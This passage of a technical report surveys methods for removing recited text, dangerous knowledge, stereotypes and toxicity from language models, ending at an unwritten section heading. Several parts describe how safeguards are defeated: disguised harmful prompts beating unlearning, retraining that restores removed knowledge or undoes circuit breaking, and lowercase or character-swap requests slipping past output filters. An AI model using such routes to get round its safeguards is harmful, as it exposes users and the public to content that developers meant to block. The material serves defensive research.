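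Kadhe and colleagues found that negation reduced Zephyr's toxic completions to 5.7%, compared with 14.6% for RMU. But in their preliminary experiments, negation could not remove dangerous knowledge without harming general performance, while RMU could. This supports choosing a method by its target, though they give no figures for the failed attempt with negation.

SPUNGE is a framework meant to improve whichever unlearning method a developer uses. It splits the forget set by some attribute, unlearns each part in a separate copy of the model, and merges the copies. For toxicity, the parts were ToxiGen statements about Mexicans, women, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people with physical disabilities. The merging step drops small weight changes, then chooses an increase or a decrease for each weight and averages only the changes in that direction. On Zephyr, adding SPUNGE to RMU cut toxic completions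 from 14.6% to 9.9%, and adding it to negation cut them from 5.7% to 3.9%. When the two parts were biology and computer security, accuracy on dangerous biology questions fell further, from 31.3% to 27.6%. The framework helped with both kinds of content, but each needed its own forget set and its own way of dividing it.

Memorized text may be harder for RMU to remove. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) puts RMU in a "no-op class" of methods, which barely changed models' fluency on the news articles they were supposed to forget.

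Image generators provide a more striking example of a general algorithm. Unified Concept Editing, which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses one formula to erase an artist's style, reduce bias in pictures of professions and block unsafe images. It edits the matrices through which the words of a prompt influence the picture:

$$\min_W\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2$$

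The vectors $c_i$ represent the phrases to edit, $v_i^*$ are their new outputs, and the second sum keeps the outputs for a list of other phrases close to those of the original matrix $W_0$. ROME solves the same kind of least-squares problem to edit facts. To erase a painter's style, the developer assigns the painter's name the output of a neutral phrase. To reduce bias, the developer shifts the output for "doctor" until the pictures show a more even mix of people.

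One formula works here because all three targets depend on words in the prompt, and every prompt passes through the matrices that the method edits. A language model has no equally convenient place to edit. A developer could change what the word "doctor" retrieves, but an insult can follow almost any prompt, and reciting a passage uses knowledge of grammar that is spread throughout the network.

### One edit for everything

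To get rid of all unwanted content at once, a developer could specify what to keep instead of what to forget. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, have a model generate a wide variety of text and then train it to become completely unsure of what it would write. At the same time, ordinary training preserves one chosen domain:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_\theta}[\log p_\theta(x)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}[-\log p_\theta(x)]$$

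The first term is smallest when every token is equally likely. For a four-token vocabulary with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average log probability is about −0.94. With 0.25 for each token, it is about −1.39, the lowest possible value. The model supplies the forgetting text itself, so nobody has to list harmful material in advance.

In the main experiment, Sasaki and colleagues chose medical instructions as the material to keep. Before unlearning, prompts designed to get around the safeguards of Llama-3.2-1B succeeded a little over half the time. Afterwards they succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, and average accuracy on medical questions fell only from 36.7% to 36.1%. Conventional unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples worked equally well against plainly worded harmful questions, but disguised versions still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Sasaki and colleagues explain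 that the disguise makes a harmful request look more like ordinary text to the model, so conventional unlearning doesn't cover it. Part of their method's safety comes from a separate check that replaces the output with a fixed refusal whenever the model's predictions are close to uniform.

Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the method removes most of the model's other abilities. The medical version of OLMo-2-7B solved 0.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, down from 71.3%, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 44.2% to 23.1%, slightly below chance. The harmful content was not gone either. After they trained a model on just 400 ordinary instructions, about 40% of attacks succeeded again.

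Sasaki and colleagues did not test their method on recitation or stereotypes. It would probably stop a medical model from reciting a novel, since novels are very unlike the medical text the model is meant to retain. Stereotypes are more likely to survive, because the model must still write about doctors and nurses, and the retained text may itself link these jobs to men and women. Specifying what to keep avoids having to list unwanted content, but it can't separate a stereotype from the useful text that contains it.

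The curvature edit also needs no list of targets, but it may leave stereotypes intact. In a general-purpose model, an edit aimed at one kind of content can even make another worse. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, found that models with reduced bias still wrote toxic text, and that detoxified models sometimes became more biased. Their method treats both as a single problem and adjusts a few parameters while the model writes, so it suppresses both kinds of content without permanently removing them.

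A developer might instead make a separate edit for each kind and merge the results, as SPUNGE does. Kadhe and colleagues merged only models that had unlearned closely related things, such as hostility towards different groups. Merging a model that has unlearned a novel with one that has unlearned abuse could be harder, because when one edit raises a weight and the other lowers it, merging discards one change. Each edit could therefore lose some of the changes it depends on.

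## Preventing each kind of content during training

A developer who controls the training data can leave unwanted text out instead of looking for its traces in the trained model. This filtering is the same for a novel, a collection of virology papers or an abusive forum, so it gives a second test of whether these kinds of content differ. If it works well for one kind and badly for another, the difference can't come from probes or causal tracing, which filtering doesn't use, but it could still come from the choice of models and tests.

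### Removing copies and skipping tokens

To prevent recitation, developers mostly use deduplication, which deletes repeated passages from the training data so that the model sees each one only once. According to *Merlin* (2026), Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing exact repeats cut verbatim memorization about tenfold. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that memorization rises by about the same amount each time the number of copies doubles. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which researchers trained new models on deduplicated data and found a significantly lower risk of leaking private text. This suggests that repetition itself increases memorization, rather than frequently copied texts just being easier to learn.

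Deduplication works because it leaves only one copy of a passage in the data, and Huang and colleagues found that a model can rarely recite much of a passage after one exposure. Slightly altered copies are harder to find, and *Merlin* cites an estimate that each contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Ten slightly different editions of a poem would therefore contribute about as much to memorization as eight identical copies.

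The goldfish loss, which *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced, leaves the copies in place and skips some of their tokens:

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_i G_i\log P(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})$$

$G_i$ is 1 for a token that counts towards the loss and 0 for one that doesn't, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens that count. Skipped tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the model isn't trained to predict them. A fixed formula applied to the tokens just before each token determines whether it is skipped, so identical copies of a passage have the same gaps. If the gaps were random, a model trained on the passage many times would eventually learn every token.

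When the model recites, it has to guess at each gap. Suppose training skips every third token, and the model predicts trained tokens with 99.9% probability and skipped ones with 95%. It then reproduces $n$ tokens with probability

$$0.999^{2n/3}\times0.95^{n/3}$$

For 16 tokens this is 75%, compared with 98% after ordinary training. For 256 tokens it is about 1%, compared with 77%.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested the method at a much larger scale in *Apertus*. Apertus is a pair of open models from Swiss research institutions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team skipped only 2% of tokens and inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, between 1 and 128 times each. Afterwards they gave the models up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. Their measure,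 Rouge-L, is the share of the original's tokens that also appear in the output in the same order, with or without gaps.

The average score was about 0.18 no matter how often the models had seen a passage, even if they had never seen it. When the models always chose the most likely token, they tended to repeat themselves, which could have lowered the score even if training had not prevented memorization. With random sampling, their vocabulary was almost as varied as that of the books, and the 70-billion-parameter model's score still did not rise above 0.18. For passages it had seen 128 times, its longest unbroken match averaged about six tokens out of 500, compared with five for unseen passages.

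*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares the goldfish loss with ordinary training. After 128 exposures, a normally trained 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most test passages, while models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. Skipping one token in fifty is enough because it leaves about ten gaps in a 500-token passage. A model that filled each gap correctly half the time would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts, and a wrong guess can make the rest of its output diverge from the passage.

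The protection failed for some famous texts. Of 10,672 inserted passages, 22 scored at least 0.7, and all 22 came from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. These works also appear on many websites, often with different line breaks. One extra token changes which tokens the formula skips, so the model can learn from one version the tokens skipped in another. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports a similar problem. In models of 70 and 405 billion parameters, the goldfish loss reduced exact recitation of newly trained text to the level of control text. But recitation by the larger model rose slightly, probably because it had already memorized the skipped tokens from Wikipedia in its original training.

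The weakness that allows models to memorize the Bible despite the goldfish loss probably also explains why the loss does so little harm to factual recall. If "Paris" is skipped in one sentence about France, the model can still learn it from thousands of others in which different tokens are skipped. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, models trained with the goldfish loss matched or outperformed ordinary ones on general benchmarks. Skipping tokens therefore prevents a model from learning a particular sequence of words but still allows it to learn the facts they express. This is good evidence that recitation and factual recall depend on different things in the training data.

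### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

To keep a model from learning a fact, a developer has to remove every document that reveals it, in whatever wording. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter. The filter looked for technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on the unwanted topics. The strict version discarded every document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version used a trained classifier in the final training stage to keep harmless documents that the strict version would have discarded.

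O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Atil and colleagues had used. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on its biology questions, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no visible loss of general ability.

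They then tried to teach the filtered models what the filter had removed, by training them on the papers used to design it. The filtering held up for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as protections added after training. One of those protections was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on unwanted topics. Further training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. This would be expected if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover, unlike the unlearned models in Deeb and Roger's retraining experiments.

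The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which is not a large obstacle in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power. Creating the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would be even harder to collect.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the paper's abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. The curvature edit similarly weakened a model's unaided recall more than its ability to find answers in a text. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

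Mixing in deliberately false biology did not make the filter more effective. The false documents often raised the models' test scores, perhaps by making the models familiar with the vocabulary. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) had more success with suppression during training, alternating ordinary training on filtered text with gradient ascent on medical text. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, its 1-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as many tokens of such papers as a model that had only been filtered. A developer can therefore leave a topic out and also make it harder to learn later. This result concerns a broad field, though, and a single address or phone number may be much easier to teach again.

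Unwanted material often appears in documents that are otherwise worth keeping, so filtering whole documents also removes a lot of harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens to avoid this.

### Facts that a developer may need to remove later

Developers cannot filter out in advance everything that people will later ask them to remove. For example, people may ask them to remove a biography's family details after the model has learned them. How well removal works then depends partly on how the training text presented the facts.

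Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models of 20 to 210 million parameters on 10,000 invented biographies, showing them one group of people ten times as often as the rest. They then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about either the frequent or the rare group. In the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on questions about where people worked fell below 20% for both groups. When asked to complete a biography instead, the model retained about 20 percentage points more of the frequent group's information. Larger models retained even more of the information they no longer gave when questioned. Training a model to say "I don't know" removed almost none of the facts, since it could still complete at least 98% of the biographies.

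The same effect of frequency appeared in OLMo-7B with real facts, such as national capitals and book authors. The earlier averaging argument may explain this, since a fact that appears in many texts is more likely to depend on weights that the model uses for other purposes.

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* tested whether facts are easier to unlearn when a model learns them in varied wording. Ruihan Wu, Konstantin Garov and Kamalika Chaudhuri fine-tuned models on invented people, describing each fact either once or in three different ways. They then compared how quickly the unwanted facts and the others disappeared during unlearning. A score of 0.5 means that both disappeared at the same rate, and a higher score means that the unwanted facts disappeared faster. Varied wording raised the score or left it unchanged in 44 of 48 comparisons, but the gains were often small. The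 largest gain for Llama2-7B was from 0.57 to 0.65.

Wu and colleagues gave every fact the same number of descriptions, while Krishnan and colleagues made some people much more frequent than others. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict, even though a fact described three times is also more frequent. Unlearning may be hardest when the target is better established than the knowledge around it.

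Mixing facts together had a larger effect. When the training text combined everything about a person into one narrative and the developer wanted to remove only some of it, most scores were close to 0.5. Scores were 0.02 to 0.13 higher when the developer removed everything about a person, and 0.09 to 0.14 higher when the targets stayed the same but each fact had its own sentence. These tests used fine-tuned models, and information from fine-tuning can be easier to remove than information from the original training, as Deeb and Roger's results with invented birthdays suggested. If the effect also holds for original training, removal would be difficult, because real biographies are mostly narratives.

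### Adding abusive text to control toxicity

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well for toxicity as for scientific knowledge. They tested models that Pratyush Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for harmful content and found that these did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models. They speculate that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, but it can't work out the result of a particular virology experiment that way.

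Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that filtering for toxicity also made models worse at recognising toxic text and at answering questions in most subjects. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues asked whether training on more toxic text could make a model easier to detoxify afterwards.

They started from the idea that a network has to represent more properties than it has dimensions, so the directions for different properties overlap. For a property with direction $v_i$ of length 1, they define entanglement as

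$$\mathcal E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Entanglement here means a direction's largest overlap with any other direction, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in this report. For example, if three properties lie along lines 60 degrees apart in two dimensions, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If the lines are at 0, 80 and 100 degrees instead, the first property has an entanglement of only 0.17, but the other two have 0.94, so a developer who steers along one of those two will also change the other.

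Li and colleagues then trained a tiny transformer with a four-dimensional residual stream on sequences from three simple random processes. The data contained twelve patterns, so the model had to represent them with overlapping directions. Even a perfectly even arrangement of twelve directions in four dimensions has an entanglement of 0.43:

$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{(12-1)\times4}}\approx0.43$$

In practice, the average for common patterns was about 0.8. Patterns rare in the training data had higher values, which fell towards the average as Li and colleagues added more examples. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on little abusive text will represent abuse along a direction that overlaps heavily with something else, and steering against that direction will do more damage.

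To test this in a language model, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The proportion of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25%. Probes on the attention heads of the 25% model detected toxic text only about one percentage point more accurately on average than probes on the model trained without 4chan data. But more heads reached high accuracy, which matters because steering relies on the most accurate heads.

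The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. The last column measures how badly each model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better there too.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
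| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The 4chan posts made the model more toxic without steering. With steering, toxicity fell until the posts' share reached 10%, then rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model.

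Comparing the models at the same steering strength exaggerates the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering damaged that model more. It is fairer to compare settings with similar prediction loss, such as strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out abuse (14.3 against 13.3). At lower steering strengths, it was slightly less toxic on those prompts too, and with less damage, so the advantage is real but depends heavily on the test.

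The results for direct preference optimization are more convincing. After this training, the clean model scored 29.7 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and the 10% model scored 13.0, while their prediction losses were almost the same. After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the difference was much smaller, with scores of 28.0 and 25.8.

These results come from one small model family and one extreme source, 4chan. Its text differs from cleaned web text in its slang and informality as well as its abuse, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Li and colleagues also warn that the best share of toxic text will vary with the model and data. If a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can switch off the steering, which leaves a model more toxic than one trained on clean text.

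More training data seems to have opposite effects on facts and toxicity. Krishnan and colleagues found that extra exposure made facts harder to unlearn, while Li and colleagues found that it made toxic style easier to steer away from. This fits the view that a developer can control toxic style through a direction that becomes clearer with more examples, while each fact has to be dealt with separately. However, the two teams used different methods and measures. Krishnan and colleagues looked for hidden information in another format, whereas Li and colleagues measured how toxic the output was. A clearer representation of toxicity may well make it both easier to suppress and harder to remove permanently.

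### Rebalancing the data behind a stereotype

Leaving data out is least suited to stereotypes, because the sentences models learn them from are mostly harmless. Developers can instead add sentences through counterfactual data augmentation, which copies each sentence that mentions a gender and swaps the gender in the copy. For example, *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) pairs "the guy programmed at his computer" with "the woman programmed at her computer". If 80 sentences in a corpus describe male doctors and 20 describe female ones, the enlarged corpus has 100 of each. The rule needs exceptions, because it would otherwise turn sentences about mothers giving birth into false sentences about fathers.

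There is little evidence that this works during original training. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, note that few researchers have studied it because retraining is expensive. They trained a small model similar to BERT on about 100 million words. One training run took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with over 500 for BERT. Their bias score averages the results on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

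Swapping genders enlarged the corpus by about 59% and clearly reduced the bias score. Adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicates reduced it only a little, so the balance between genders mattered more than the extra text. Another method used a language model to randomly change the race or gender of people in the text. It reduced bias further and slightly improved the trained model's language ability.

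These scores have the weaknesses described earlier. Among the 25 models Trhlik and colleagues compared, those with better language skills tended to have higher bias scores, so a method that slows learning can appear to reduce bias. Gender swapping slowed learning at first, but the random duplicates caused a similar loss of performance with much less reduction in bias. Trhlik and colleagues did not test whether the retrained model still knew true facts about groups, or whether the stereotypes returned after further training on ordinary text. They recommend using such small models to find promising methods, which developers would then have to confirm on larger ones.

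They also removed every sentence that a classifier had labelled toxic or hateful, about 3% of the corpus, and the bias score fell significantly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so some of what the model had learned about groups came from openly hostile text. If this result and that of Li and colleagues both hold for larger models, filtering out abuse to weaken stereotypes may make a model's toxic style harder to steer.

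## Choosing an intervention by the kind of content

People who complain about a model's output rarely know what kind of content caused it, so the developer has to find out before choosing a method. For example, if a chatbot writes that immigrants are lazy, it may be quoting a memorized text, drawing on a stereotype, or writing abusively about everyone. Researchers have published several classifications of what language models learn, each based on a different criterion.

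### What the published classifications sort by

Hartmann and colleagues divide the information a model retains into six types: verbatim text, facts, ideas and algorithms, writing styles, properties of the training distribution, and alignment goals, meaning the standards of behaviour developers train into a model. They put toxicity under writing styles. Stereotypes fit best under properties of the training distribution, since the researchers' examples of that type include the share of software engineers in the training text who are women.

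Identifying the type of content is not enough to decide whether to remove it, because every type on this list has benefits as well as risks. A model that can quote is useful for writing book reviews, but it may also leak a private letter. An emergency service's phone number has the same form as a private person's, but only the private one is a problem.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues study what a model's output shares with its training text. They distinguish verbatim, factual and stylistic memorization. In stylistic memorization, the facts differ but the formatting or favourite phrases are similar.

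In one study of how these kinds arise, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent 100 events and write a structured fact sheet for each, then documents in five styles, including news articles and blog posts. They trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of about 5% invented text and 95% ordinary web text, then tested them with multiple-choice questions about the events. They left out questions that GPT-4o could answer without the documents.

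Models trained on the fact sheets overfitted almost immediately, yet their answers improved the least. Models trained on the varied documents learned more usable facts. This suggests that verbatim and factual memorization arise under different conditions. However, the training set contained only about 66 fact sheets, so each one appeared in training far more often than any one of the varied documents, which makes it hard to separate the effect of repetition from that of uniform wording.

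Factual and stylistic memorization were harder to tell apart. In one experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues left a third of the events out of training, and Llama-3.1-8B improved almost as much on questions about those events as on questions about the rest. The model may have learned what kind of answer is usually right in such texts, or the invented stories may have overlapped. Either way, a fall in question accuracy after unlearning does not prove that a model has lost the targeted facts, because it may have lost some of this general familiarity instead. Control questions about similar events that the model never trained on would help an evaluator estimate how much of this familiarity was lost.

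A simpler division separates facts, such as the ingredients of a weapon, from tendencies, such as dishonesty. Researchers have mostly used weight editing on facts and steering on tendencies. Skills such as programming fit neither category, because programming takes more than a list of facts and isn't a tendency to behave in a certain way. A developer might still want to remove part of a skill, such as the ability to write malware.

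Bogen and colleagues ask whether a developer can identify the training data responsible for the unwanted content. The answer helps a developer decide whether to delete data, but it doesn't predict what a model will produce afterwards. A model retrained without a particular phone number could still generate it, because the model has learned the general pattern of phone numbers. If a user supplies someone's address and demographic details, the model might also infer that person's health from what it learned about similar people.

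### Content that fits more than one kind

Suppose a model recites a page of a nineteenth-century novel that contains a racial slur. A toxicity detector flags the page, but steering the model away from toxicity might only change one word and misquote the novel. The developer can check whether the model also uses slurs when writing about other subjects. If it does, the problem is toxic style. If the slur appears only in this passage, the developer has to decide whether the model should quote the book at all.

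A statistically accurate stereotype is harder to deal with. The fact that most nurses are women is useful in an answer about the nursing workforce but harmful when the model assumes a particular nurse is a woman. The developer therefore has to change when the model uses the association instead of deleting it.

A model can write a story in an author's style without using any of the author's sentences. Kirchenbauer and colleagues would call this stylistic memorization. Because the style can carry over to any subject, it resembles toxic style more than recitation. Training a model not to recite the author's books may therefore leave the style intact. Steering might reduce it, but none of the steering experiments described earlier targeted an author's style. Hartmann and colleagues see a copyright risk when a model combines a writing style with the general idea of a work.

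The calm disparagement of minority groups in ToxiGen is partly stereotype and partly hostility. A developer can test whether stereotype or hostility matters more in a model by varying the group and the subject. A model that disparages only certain groups needs an intervention on stereotypes, but if it is just as contemptuous about unrelated subjects such as football clubs, the intervention should target toxic style. Many models will probably need both.

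A dangerous procedure combines facts, such as which substances react, with skill, such as working out why an attempt failed. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high school chemistry curriculum, and removing all of that material would ruin a model for legitimate chemistry. If the developer keeps the material, a user who already has a recipe can ask the model to explain the difficult steps. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models likewise lacked the dangerous facts but could use them when someone supplied them. Filtering the training data is therefore a reasonable way to deal with the facts, but dealing with the skill requires limiting who can use the model and monitoring what they ask.

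### Sorting by topic, by harm or by mechanism

Companies often organise their policies by topic, which helps them collect test prompts. But topic is a poor basis for choosing a method, because one topic can include several kinds of content. "Harry Potter" covers recited passages, facts about the plot and Rowling's style. "Gender" covers insults, stereotypes and true statistics.

Sorting by harm is better for deciding what an intervention has to achieve. Hiding the output may be enough for someone who only wants strangers to stop finding their information, but it doesn't answer the objection that a company trained on their data without consent. In a 2019 case about search results, the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to stop showing certain links in the relevant countries. Bogen and colleagues explain that the ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying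 data.

The same harm can come from different mechanisms. A model can violate someone's privacy by reciting a memorized letter or by inferring their illness from general patterns, and deleting the letter would not stop the inference. Developers should therefore decide what an intervention must achieve based on the harm, then look for methods that can achieve it given the mechanism.

The evidence about mechanisms, particularly about form, may be too weak to guide the choice of intervention. A developer should therefore rely most on the tests for triggers and entanglement, which they can run on their own model. Location and form matter mainly for methods that depend on them, such as editing a chosen layer or projecting out a direction.

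### What makes a forget set difficult

Entanglement is also one of two factors that Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, found to affect how difficult unlearning is. They worked with image classifiers and compared the internal representations of the forget set $S$ and the retain set $R$:

$$\text{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_S\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_S-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

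Here $\phi_i$ is the representation of image $i$ just before the final layer, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the averages for the two sets, and $\mu$ is the average for all images. The score is high when each set is widely spread but their averages are close together. For example, if each representation is a single number, with the retain set at 0 and 2 and the forget set at 8 and 10, the score is 2/16, or 0.125. Moving the forget set to 2 and 4 raises the score to 2.

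The other factor is memorization, defined as the model's chance of labelling an image correctly after training on it, minus its chance without training on it. If a model is right 95% of the time after training on an odd picture of a cat and 20% of the time without it, the picture scores 0.75. A typical cat picture might score 0.01, because the model would label it correctly anyway.

Zhao and colleagues judged each unlearning method by how closely the resulting model matched one retrained without the forget set. They compared the two models' accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new images. Differences of 10, 5 and 2 percentage points give a score of 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. All the methods did worse when the forget and retain sets were more entangled, and most did worse when the forget set was more memorized. Methods that train the model on wrong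 labels were an exception, doing better on highly memorized forget sets than on less memorized ones, though they did very badly on highly entangled sets. Dividing the forget set into more uniform parts and unlearning each separately improved several methods' results.

If the same factors matter in language models, a stereotype is hard to remove because it is entangled with a great deal of legitimate knowledge. Each sentence about a male doctor would have a memorization score near zero, since no single one makes much difference. A random phone number is the opposite case, because a model can hardly guess it without having seen it and little else depends on it.

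### A decision table

The first table applies the four tests and adds two practical questions: whether the content must be impossible to recover or only kept out of the model's output, and whether the developer can identify the training data that produced it. The entries on location and form come mostly from models with 0.1 to 9 billion parameters.

| | Recited passage | Fact | Stereotyped association | Toxic style |
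|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Partly in low layers, the rest spread out | Often a range of middle layers | Studies disagree | Many neurons in many layers |
| Form | A mixture of specific memory and general language ability | A link from subject to answer | A link from group to attribute, with many parts involved | To a large extent a direction |
| Trigger | The opening, a later stretch or the title | Questions about the subject in almost any wording | Mentions of the group, or cues to it | Prompts on almost any subject |
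| Entanglement | Grammar and common phrases | Related facts | True knowledge about groups | Recognition of abuse, some harmless vocabulary |
| Unrecoverable or unseen? | Often unseen, depending on the legal claim | Unrecoverable if private or dangerous | Usually unseen, meaning no effect on decisions | Usually unseen |
| Identifiable training data? | The main text, but rarely every quotation | Sometimes, if the fact is rare | Rarely | Overt abuse, but not every source |

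The second table gives a first choice for each kind and the circumstances in which something else is better.

| | Recited passage | Fact | Stereotyped association | Toxic style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Train the model against reciting in general | Edit weights for a few corrections; filter training data for a dangerous field | Train on matched sentences while protecting true statements about groups | Preference training, with conditional steering if needed |
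| Known cost | Loss of wanted quotations | Edits disturb related facts; filters discard harmless text | Protection covers only what someone listed | The ability to write abuse remains |
| Check that would expose failure | Start later in the passage, reword the request, ask by title | Retrain on unrelated facts, then test the removed ones | Reword the sentences and test true facts about groups | Try new subjects and calm hostility, then retrain briefly |
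| Output filter better when | The developer has the exact text and runs the system | The fact has a fixed form, such as a phone number | Almost never | The abuse is overt and the developer runs the system |
| Retraining better when | The objection is to the use of the text in training | The content must be unrecoverable | A small, biased fine-tuning set is the source | Rarely, since less abuse in the data may make style harder to control |

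Facts are the hardest kind of content to choose an intervention for. A developer can edit a few facts in a finished model, but the retraining experiments give little reason to believe that the old ones are gone. If a finished model contains dangerous knowledge that nobody should be able to recover, the developer's best options are to train a new model on filtered data or to keep the weights private and control access.

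For stereotypes and toxic style, suppression is often an adequate goal. An employer needs a hiring tool to treat applicants fairly, and it can do so even if its model still encodes the fact that most nurses are women. Suppression is less adequate when the developer publishes the weights.

### What an output filter can catch

A filter checks a model's output before the user sees it and leaves the model unchanged. Hartmann and colleagues describe one that Daphne Ippolito and colleagues designed to prevent recitation. It stores the short sequences of words in the training text in a compact form called a Bloom filter and looks up each new sequence the model writes. If a sequence matches, the system generates different tokens until it finds no match.

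An output filter works well against exact copying but is easy to avoid. A user can ask for the text in lower case, or ask the model to replace every "a" with 4 and every "o" with 0. The developer can make the filter ignore capitals and spacing, but can't anticipate every disguise. The filter also blocks quotations that are legal. Bogen and colleagues note that none of the unlearning methods they discuss, including filters, can determine whether a use is fair under US copyright law, partly because that depends on what the user does with the text.

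A filter for abuse or other content without fixed wording has to be a classifier. Even an accurate classifier blocks a lot of harmless text if the target is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 outputs is abusive, and the classifier catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 outputs, it blocks 99 abusive ones and 999 harmless ones.

A filter also needs information about what it blocks. To keep a person's address out of a model's answers, the operator may have to store the address in the filter, which is a problem if the person has asked the company to delete it. Filters for copyrighted characters have a similar problem, since a classifier that recognises Spiderman was probably trained on pictures of Spiderman. A filter also protects only the system that includes it, so people who download the weights can run the model without it.

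Stereotypes usually escape a filter, because it judges one output at a time and a stereotype shows only across many.

### A novel that the model recites

A publisher complains that a chatbot reproduces pages of a recent novel. The developer first tests passages from throughout the book, then runs the same prompts on a model that was not trained on it, to exclude wording that any competent model would predict. One control model is only a rough guide, because randomness in training can make two models trained on the same data give different outputs.

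The developer then has to find out what the publisher is asking for. Bogen and colleagues explain that, under US law, copying may occur when a company collects training data, when it trains the model, and when the model produces something substantially similar to a protected work. Some of this copying may be fair use. Suppression may be enough if the publisher objects only to the output, but a filter doesn't address an objection to the training itself.

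If the chatbot runs on the developer's own servers, the quickest measure is a filter that compares its output with the full text of the novel. The publisher can supply the text, so the developer doesn't need to search the training data. Training the model against recitation, as in ParaPO, adds protection if someone gets around the filter. Editing or unlearning individual passages is less attractive because these changes often fail when the prompt starts elsewhere in the text, and damage to the model can accumulate over many passages.

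The developer should test the result with prompts that start in the middle of a chapter, ask for the novel by title, or request the text in lower case. Each kind of prompt needs many attempts, because a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of seeing a passage that has a 0.1% chance of appearing in any one of them. The developer should also check that the model can still quote books that are out of copyright.

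If the developer publishes the weights, the filter no longer applies and further training may bring the text back, so it is better to leave the novel out of the next model's training data. Similar text may still appear, since reviews and fan sites may quote long extracts. Bogen and colleagues give a comparable example from the image generator CommonCanvas. Its developers used only openly licensed pictures, but these included people's photographs of Mickey Mouse, and the model can still draw something that resembles him.

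### A hiring assistant that favours men

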